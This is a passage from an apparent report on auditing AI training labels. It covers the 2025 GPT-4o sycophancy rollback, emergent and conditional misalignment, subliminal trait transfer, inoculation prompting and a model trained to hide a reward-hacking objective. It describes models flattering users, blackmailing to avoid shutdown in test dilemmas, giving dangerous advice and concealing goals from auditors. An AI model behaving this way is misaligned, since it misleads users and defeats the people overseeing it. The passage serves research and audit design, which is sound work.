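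Gujarat's ordinary system already resembled accreditation, with required degrees, regular recertification, mandatory rotation and the threat of losing approval. Auditors still reported false numbers on a large scale. An accreditation body could do better by having a second team repeat a random fifth of a certifier's audits, even if clients kept paying the certifier. Duflo and colleagues would expect this to work less well than the full set of reforms tested in Gujarat.

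### Random auditors and a common fund for labeling

Under random assignment, a labeling company would apply to an independent registry, which would draw an auditor from a list of qualified ones. The list might be very short for specialized work, such as medical answers in Thai. Auditors also need time to understand a labeling pipeline, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where this takes a lot of time. Since returning auditors report fewer violations, changing auditors every two or three years might be a reasonable compromise.

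Each company could pay a set fee into a common fund, which would pay the auditor whatever the result. The fee must cover the checking. If a pharmacist needs five minutes per pair and charges $100 an hour, relabeling 500 pairs costs about $4,200. A $3,000 certificate can't include that work, so customers could use a certificate's price to judge how much checking was possible.

The law required Gujarat's plants to submit audits, but most labeling companies can go without a certificate or buy one from a certifier outside the fund. Large AI developers could prevent this by accepting only certificates from the fund, though they would need to want honest reports about their own suppliers.

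### Measuring a judgment twice

Backchecks are easiest for facts about how the labeling happened. A second auditor can check whether the nurse named in the ibuprofen file exists, passed the exam and was working that day. Labels are also easier to recheck than smoke, because the second auditor can examine the same items months later if someone has kept an unaltered copy.

A judgment about whether a label is right is harder to repeat. Suppose an auditor checks 500 labeled pairs against the labeling rules, and a second team checks the same pairs without seeing the auditor's verdicts. The table gives two invented results.

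| Who calls the label wrong? | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Both the auditor and the second team | 10 | 10 |
| Only the auditor | 30 | 10 |
| Only the second team | 30 | 50 |
| Neither | 430 | 430 |
| Error rate the auditor reports | 8% | 4% |
| Error rate the second team reports | 8% | 12% |

Each auditor agrees with the second team on 440 pairs, or 88%, so, as with the Gujarat score, the direction of the errors is more informative than their number. Auditor A's disagreements go equally in both directions, as one would expect if the rules were vague or the cases close. Auditor B's favor the client by 50 to 10. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million times.

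Auditor B may still be honest, because the second team could just be stricter. Some labels have no correct value to check against, unlike pollution, which has a true level that better instruments can approach. The registry could have the same second team check several auditors' work and look for one who is unusually lenient. To find out whether all the auditors are too lenient, it could secretly add pairs with obvious errors, such as an answer that recommends ten times the safe dose.

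To check labels that record public opinion, the second team would need to survey new people from the same population, because asking a second expert wouldn't repeat the measurement. If 60% of 1,000 labelers found a joke offensive, a new sample of 1,000 should usually give a result within about four percentage points of that. A larger gap would be a reason to examine how the company recruited its labelers.

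Reported error rates that cluster just below a limit can also expose false reports, without any relabeling. Suppose a certificate allows an error rate of up to 5%. If a company's true rate is 4.5%, an honest auditor who samples 500 labels would find a rate above 5% about a quarter of the time. If auditors reported rates between 4.5% and 5% for every one of 100 companies, they would almost certainly be adjusting the numbers.

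### Paying for accuracy

Paying labeling auditors for each error they found would encourage them to invent errors. Gujarat's auditors gained nothing by exaggerating, because their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. A labeling scheme could pay auditors the same way for checking facts and catching planted errors. On close judgments, it would do better to penalize only a consistent bias, since paying for agreement on each pair would teach auditors to guess what the second team thinks.

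Accurate reports would improve the labels only if errors had consequences. Gujarat's worst polluters cut their pollution when accurate numbers were about to reach the regulator, which could cut off their electricity. A labeling company would have little reason to improve its labels if customers bought the data regardless of the audit.

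## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, but labels can cause problems even when every record is true. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, trained partly on ratings from ChatGPT users. This version was so sycophantic (eager to flatter and agree with users) that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It describes a milder example in which a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy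 cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

### What changed in training

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight of each of these reward signals affects what the model learns.

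The April update combined changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback. One change was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It does not seem to have published an experiment that undoes one change at a time, so exactly how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

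An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer leads by

(1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w

The frank answer scores 0.4 points higher than the flattering one when w is 0.2, but 0.2 points lower when w is 0.4, in which case training favors flattery. The ratings are identical in both cases, so an auditor who examined only the ratings could not tell the two cases apart.

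### Why the tests raised no alarm

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI then gave a few candidate versions to a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users preferred a version employees called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

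OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI had a warning but released the model because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

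The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, users were complaining loudly. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The previous version was sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman indicated this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than older ones.

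The trial was a poor check on the ratings because it partly relied on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers users prefer, and how much people use the model. If users reward flattery in the training data, they will probably reward it in the trial too. Recruiters who label both the training and the test data can hide their own prejudice in the same way.

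An experiment with 2,405 participants, published in *Science* in 2026, supports this explanation. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that after one conversation with a flattering AI, people were surer they were right and less willing to apologize or reconcile, but they trusted the AI more and wanted to use it again. A trial that measures satisfaction and return visits could therefore make sycophancy look like an improvement.

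### How a mild preference grows

Suppose a user asks about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets and adds, "I'm sure it's fine." The model agrees, and the user clicks thumbs-up. The click accurately records the user's opinion, but a reward model trained on many such clicks may learn to score agreement above correction.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what happens next. In a simplified version of their formula, every answer that agrees with the user's mistake gets the same score, and so does every answer that corrects it. Then

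odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(kg)

where g is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, and k measures how strongly training pushes the model toward high scores.

If raters choose agreement over correction 62% of the time, g is about 0.49 under the standard reward-model formula. A model that agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time before training would then agree with them 29% of the time if k is 1, and 64% of the time if k is 4. If raters preferred correction, g would be negative and the same training would make the model less sycophantic.

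Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, generating more answers and picking the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy, while on the others it reduced it. Human feedback can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the question.

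They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may hold the misconception themselves. They did not test this, but if true, it would make thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings riskier than comparisons by independent labelers.

### What researchers knew in 2023

Eighteen months before the update, Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants gave warmer feedback on texts that users said they liked, and often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem even when they could identify the poet. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked whether it was sure.

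To find out whether labels contributed, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered:

P(labeler prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. σ turns the total into a probability, as in a reward model. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

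Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of labelers' choices, though not always the strongest. Labelers also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. An auditor who read a few hundred pairs could easily miss a preference that small.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote answers to 266 misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answers, which were the best of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections contained no explanation. When the corrections explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored them higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human labelers who could not look anything up also chose the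 truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy in Claude 2. But when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three forms they measured became less common.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Agreeing with the user is not always a fault, since the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge both the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

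| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People recruited in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreeing with the user is warranted. The largest gap in the last column comes from people judging answers in their own chats. This fits the conjecture about thumbs ratings, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

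In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found that preference data may not be the main source of sycophancy. They ran three tests on three open models after each stage of training. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had learned from example answers. Example answers are labels too, so this result gives an auditor more data to inspect. But the models were small, and larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers.

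For Olmo 3, Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy rose two to four points after the preference stage, whereas the earlier study of its preference data found that sycophantic agreement more than doubled. Different tests may explain the gap. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticize researchers for not checking whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. A certificate of "low sycophancy" would need to specify the test.

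Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without giving them any information about the user, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by about seven points on average. Labels alone can't determine this increase, because it depends on the user information the product gives the model.

### What each kind of assurance could have caught

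There is no public sign that an outsider audited OpenAI's ratings. An auditor would probably have found real users, accurate timestamps and unaltered clicks. Backchecks like Gujarat's would not have helped either, because users would probably still have liked the same answers a few days later. The ratings accurately recorded what users liked, but OpenAI wanted a model that followed the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy. The labels could meet every requirement and still produce the wrong behavior, as the software on the 737 MAX did.

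Testing failed because OpenAI had not made a test for sycophancy part of its release process. Sycophancy was common enough for users to notice within two days, unlike catastrophic failures in aviation, which are too rare to measure by testing. Suppose an update raised the share of sycophantic answers from 10% to 20%. Comparing 500 conversations with the old version and 500 with the new one would detect the increase about 99% of the time. Reading them at one minute each would take about 17 hours, and OpenAI had the resources to do this many times over.

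An audit of the labeling rules would probably have flagged the risk if it covered how the ratings were used in training. Thumbs ratings have no detailed rules about what makes an answer good, so the auditor would have had to ask what a model would do to get as many thumbs-ups as possible. Flattery is an obvious answer, especially to someone who had read the 2023 study. But an audit of a labeling company would have missed the problem, because OpenAI collected these ratings from its own users and decided how much weight to give them.

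It is much harder to tell from the rules how large the risk is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", which any competent auditor would object to. The researchers then trained copies of a small model using an AI judge that followed these rules, and other copies using rules that favored the opposite of each value.

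Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set of rules and 36.9% with the second, compared with 37.9% under neutral rules. Rules that look alarming therefore raised the rate by only two points, even though the team had picked values likely to cause trouble. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some raised the rate and others lowered it. An auditor who rejected every rule that mentioned warmth or support would raise many false alarms.

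Such an audit would have been most useful if it had required a test for sycophancy before the release. A written warning alone might have achieved little, since OpenAI went ahead despite the doubts of its own experts.

### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when results from user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI had already announced that it would change how it used feedback so as to favor users' long-term satisfaction.

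OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These are large improvements, but a developer that trains a model to lower a score should also check the model with an independent measure, because the model can learn subtle flattery that the scoring method overlooks.

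Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The commercial pressure that had favored HH remained. A year later, PCWPlus.hu's *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

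## Experiments on how models generalize from their training data

People could fairly easily guess that training on thumbs-up clicks might produce flattery, but researchers have also found training data whose effects almost nobody would guess from reading it. Their experiments are relevant to the third question, whether a model learns what its labels show. Most are small enough that the researchers could change one thing at a time and compare the results.

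### Insecure code

In the best-known case, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 example answers to programming requests. Each answer contained code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the trained models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from one narrow kind of bad behavior to many others is called emergent misalignment.

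The researchers also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns the character that best explains the answers, and that an assistant looks malicious if it adds flaws to someone's program without telling them, but not if it supplies examples for a class.

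A certifier who graded only the answers would give the two insecure datasets the same score. One who also read the requests could tell them apart, but would probably predict only that the first dataset makes a model write bad code.

The size of the effect depends on which questions are used. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original study's figure of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions that its team picked afterward because they produced interesting behavior. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6%.

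### Which models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They asked each model to finish each of 240 neutral sentences three times, and an AI judge scored the results. One sentence began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about confronting the person with a gun.

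GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Three others were affected in one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, since alignment fell in all four large models it covers. A developer could use less compute by testing its labels on a small model to set a limit for a hazard plan, but it could then miss an effect that appears only in the large model.

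The amount of training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code. In one run, the largest DeepSeek model had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill by step 8 of 40 but showed no measurable misalignment. By the end of training it was badly misaligned. The training data was the same throughout, so inspecting it could not have distinguished the two copies.

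Stopping training early worked this well in five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, and kept at least 90% of the skill. It may not remove the problem completely, since the early copy of one large Qwen model behaved much like the fully trained one under hostile prompts.

Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues, who found that training on bad medical answers caused stronger emergent misalignment than training on bad code, with a rate of about 42% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Wrong labels on questions like the ibuprofen one could therefore affect much more than a model's advice about ibuprofen. But these experiments used datasets of mostly or entirely bad answers, whereas a real labeling company's mistakes would be mixed with a lot of good data.

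### Bad data diluted with good

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether dilution helps by training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the insecure code and ordinary, helpful chat answers. They then asked the models the eight original questions, first normally and then with an instruction to give the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data.

| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, normal format | Misaligned answers, Python format |
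|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A model trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers in the Python format. The researchers call this conditional misalignment because it appears only when something in the conversation resembles the bad data.

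The trigger can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on good data helped more. After 10,000 helpful chat examples, a GPT-4o model that had first learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the Python format, still about ten times its rate in the normal format. These results are a problem for a certifier who sets a maximum error rate, because a 5% limit would allow the smallest of these mixtures, and the finished model would probably pass a standard test.

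### Changing the instruction

Results from the security-class dataset suggested that the request in a training example can change what a model learns from the answer. In 2025, two groups deliberately used this effect, and both called the technique inoculation prompting. A developer who must train on flawed data adds an instruction that asks for the flaw, then removes the instruction when the model is deployed.

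The formula for the training loss on an example answer shows most clearly why this works. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. In an invented example, a model writes insecure code 1% of the time after a normal request and 50% of the time when told to be malicious. The loss is about 4.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so training has much less to change when the instruction is there. Training can link the insecure code to the instruction and leave the model's usual behavior mostly unchanged.

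Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on the insecure code with the added instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%. Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the instructions that brought out the bad behavior most strongly before training left the least of it afterward. Developers can therefore compare instructions without doing a training run for each one.

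The bad behavior is easy to bring back, though. Tan and colleagues brought it back with the instruction "You are evil" and, to some degree, with instructions that merely mentioned writing code. Dubiński and colleagues found that even harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could bring it back. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

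They also revisited a dataset that mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers matching details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. After training on it, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the distinctive format of those 90 questions. When training included the inoculating instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten trained models called themselves Hitler no more than 1% of the time. Putting the instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also often triggered the behavior. Far fewer prompts triggered it after training with a second inoculating instruction, so the results vary a lot with the wording.

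A reviewer who read the 90 answers one at a time could approve them all, because nothing is wrong with an answer that expresses a liking for Wagner, for example. Someone who read them together might notice whose biography they describe, but these answers make up only 3% of the data.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Readers have even less to go on in *Subliminal Learning*, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), who repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe these steps:

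1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favorite animal.

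After training on only numbers, the student model sometimes answers "cat" much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, they found it for only four animals. The effect was strongest when the teacher and student started from the same model.

Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, offer a partial explanation. At some points in the lists, the teacher writes a digit that the student would not have predicted. When the researchers left those digits out of training, the effect disappeared. The teacher's preference for cats seems to shift its choice of digits slightly, and a student with the same internal numbers can match those choices most easily by developing the same preference. For a model with different internal numbers, the digits would have no particular connection to cats.

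The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size is set by its rank. With a teacher model set up to favor wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. Training all the model's parameters instead produced no effect.

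The system prompt also affected how often the student mentioned wolves. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker, mentioned them 50% of the time when tested with that prompt and about 13% of the time without it. With a ChatGPT system prompt in both training and testing, the rate reached 98%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, but that conclusion may be too strong. The original results with GPT models came from OpenAI's training service. Nief and colleagues say that OpenAI does not reveal how the service trains models, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes it as training all the parameters. If that is right, LoRA can't explain those results. Even if Nief and colleagues are right, LoRA is common enough that the risk would still matter, and an auditor would need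 to know the training settings to judge it.

### Traits hidden in preference labels

A love of wolves is harmless, and few developers train chatbots on random numbers. Many do use AI judges to choose between answers, however, and Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge can pass on a trait in the same way. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, an ordinary student model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge, another copy of the same model, scored each list c by how much a love of cats raised its probability:

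score(c) = log P(c | judge loves cats) − log P(c | neutral judge)

The researchers used the highest-scoring list as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring list as the rejected one. They trained one student on these pairs with direct preference optimization and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The first student showed a stronger preference for cats than a control did, and the second showed a weaker one. The two students differed by 13.3 points on the researchers' measure of preference, about twice the effect of training on lists from a teacher that preferred cats. Both students trained on the same pairs, so only the direction of the labels can explain the gap.

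The effect was also strong for lions but weak for pandas. The judge was the same kind of model as the student, and the researchers calculated its choices from its internal probabilities. Developers more often ask a judge to write a verdict, but the team tried this only in preliminary tests. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to judges whose scores guide reinforcement learning. It compares two students whose judges favor different animals, so that changes common to both cancel out. It also finds that the scores pass the hidden trait to the student.

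Training data can pass on a trait even if no label has been falsified. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that starts with ordinary preference pairs. For each pair, a teacher model calculates how much a hidden instruction would strengthen its preference for the chosen answer. The researchers then train a student on the pairs with high scores. The student acquires the trait in the instruction to a greater degree than a student trained on a random selection. This works even when the student and teacher are different models, so a developer can't rule out hidden traits by using someone else's model as the judge.

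An auditor could relabel every pair in such a dataset and agree with every label, because the bias lies in which pairs are missing. The same paper describes software called SALVE that examines the selected data as a whole and recovers instructions that reflect the hidden trait. An auditor with a similar tool might detect the bias by looking for a pattern across the dataset instead of judging each label.

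### Which model wrote the answers

There is some evidence of similar effects in a commercial developer's data. Engels and Nanda's (2026) team at Google DeepMind found that many of Gemini's safety-related traits came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. An obvious remedy was to delete the examples that showed an unwanted trait, but this often worked surprisingly badly (*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*).

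Engels and Nanda studied three traits, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario. They traced the traits by comparing Gemini's training with that of the open model Olmo. For the two traits named here, the main cause was the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts and answers did not, possibly because the rest of the data still carried the trait while the new answers taught the model being trained something that counteracted it. Engels and Nanda call the work informal and say they still don't know which features of the data were responsible.

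In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model write obviously wrong answers to the same trivia questions, under the same instruction, and trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. When tested with that instruction, the copy trained on GPT-4.1's own answers gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with 22% for the copy trained on Qwen's. Similar and even opposite instructions also triggered misalignment in the copy trained on Qwen's answers, but not in the other. A reviewer would have marked every answer in both sets wrong. Self-written answers also led to less misalignment when a DeepSeek model was trained, but not when Qwen was.

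### Teaching reasons as well as actions

A model can also learn less from good labels than the labels demonstrate. Anthropic found this when it tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that was about to be shut down could blackmail an engineer to prevent it. In others, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes these attempts. The researchers used models that had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so the models could not have learned about the tests from their pre-training data.

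They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented dilemmas much like those in the tests. An AI judge made sure the assistant behaved well in every one. Next they had a model write answers under extra instructions, such as to think about honesty and work within society's rules. They removed those instructions before training. These answers tended to include the assistant's reasons for behaving well. In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The amounts of data are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

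| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behavior only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, answers written under the best instruction | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Every answer in the first two training datasets showed good behavior, so a check for correct behavior would have rated them equally. The difference came from the explanations in the answers. The researchers got similar results when they cut every dataset to 8,000 examples, so dataset size doesn't explain the difference.

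Training on test-like dilemmas improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Training on the advice data led to better results on an older version of Anthropic's broader assessment, although that data looked much less like the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on test-like dilemmas, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training of this kind makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A developer that wrote its labels to match a certifier's test could cause the same problem.

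In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Skipping this step raised the misbehavior rate from about 1% to 19%, while skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised it only to 2%. A certifier who learned that the final rewrite had been skipped would therefore have useful evidence, even if the unrevised answers all looked acceptable.

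In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training survived later reinforcement learning. The order of training may also matter. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) is about how what a model learns earlier affects what it learns from later alignment training, which would mean that two models could learn different things from the same labels.

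Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why their methods work, and that other developers may get different results. They also tested mainly Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two views are compatible, since some training data can generalize much better than most. But if the company that makes the model often can't predict how well its training will generalize, an outside certifier is unlikely to be able to predict it by reading the labels.

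### What records of origin can add

Inspecting labels one by one misses most of these effects. In several of the experiments, however, records of how the data was produced would reveal problems that can't be seen in the data itself.

| What influenced the model | Visible to someone reading the data? | Where a certifier could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request for insecure code | Yes, next to the answer | The data itself |
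| An inoculating instruction | Only if the file includes instructions | The exact input to the training run |
| A teacher's love of cats | No | The name of the teacher model and its instructions |
| A judge's love of cats | No | The name of the judge model and its instructions |
| A biased selection of pairs | Not in any single pair | The rejected pairs and the selection rule |
| Removed instructions to think about ethics | Only indirectly, in the style | The log of how a model wrote the answers |

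Such records can also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a model was trained on data containing 20% insecure code, one conversation in 1,000 asks for an answer as a Python string, and 22% of the answers in that format are misaligned. If all its other answers are aligned, about one conversation in 4,500 contains a misaligned answer. A tester who picked conversations at random would need about 13,500 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one. A tester who knew about the insecure code could start with Python formats and would need about 12 for the same chance.

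The records would have to be complete, because researchers found in 2025 that a small number of corrupted documents can compromise a model. Spot checks rarely find anything that rare, as the arithmetic for the Chinese standard showed. A record of where each file came from at least lets a developer find everything from a source that turns out to be bad. The Gemini results suggest that the developer should then consider having another model rewrite the answers from that source instead of just deleting them.

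These results also make undisclosed chatbot use more serious. If a labeler who is supposed to be a pharmacist pastes in a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen, the answer may be correct, and an expert who relabels it will approve. But the file will list the wrong author, and the developer will have no reason to check whether that chatbot has traits the developer would not want in its own model. It therefore matters whether the labeling happened as recorded, even when every label is right.

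A labeling company can supply only some of these facts. It may know which model wrote an answer and under what instruction, but not which model the developer will train, at what LoRA rank or for how many steps. Even an accurate record isn't enough to predict what the student will learn. The record might show that Qwen3-32B wrote 125,000 answers, as in Olmo 3's preference data, but someone still has to find out what traits Qwen3-32B has and whether the student picked them up.

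## Auditors with access to training data

An auditor who can examine both the training data and the finished model can look for a suspicious pattern in the data, then test whether the model learned it. To measure how much this helps, researchers build models with known faults and ask auditors to find the faults.

### A model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models by exploiting biases that reward models supposedly have. For example, the model recommended bottled water too often. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 52 of these biases. The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective, then had four teams investigate it.

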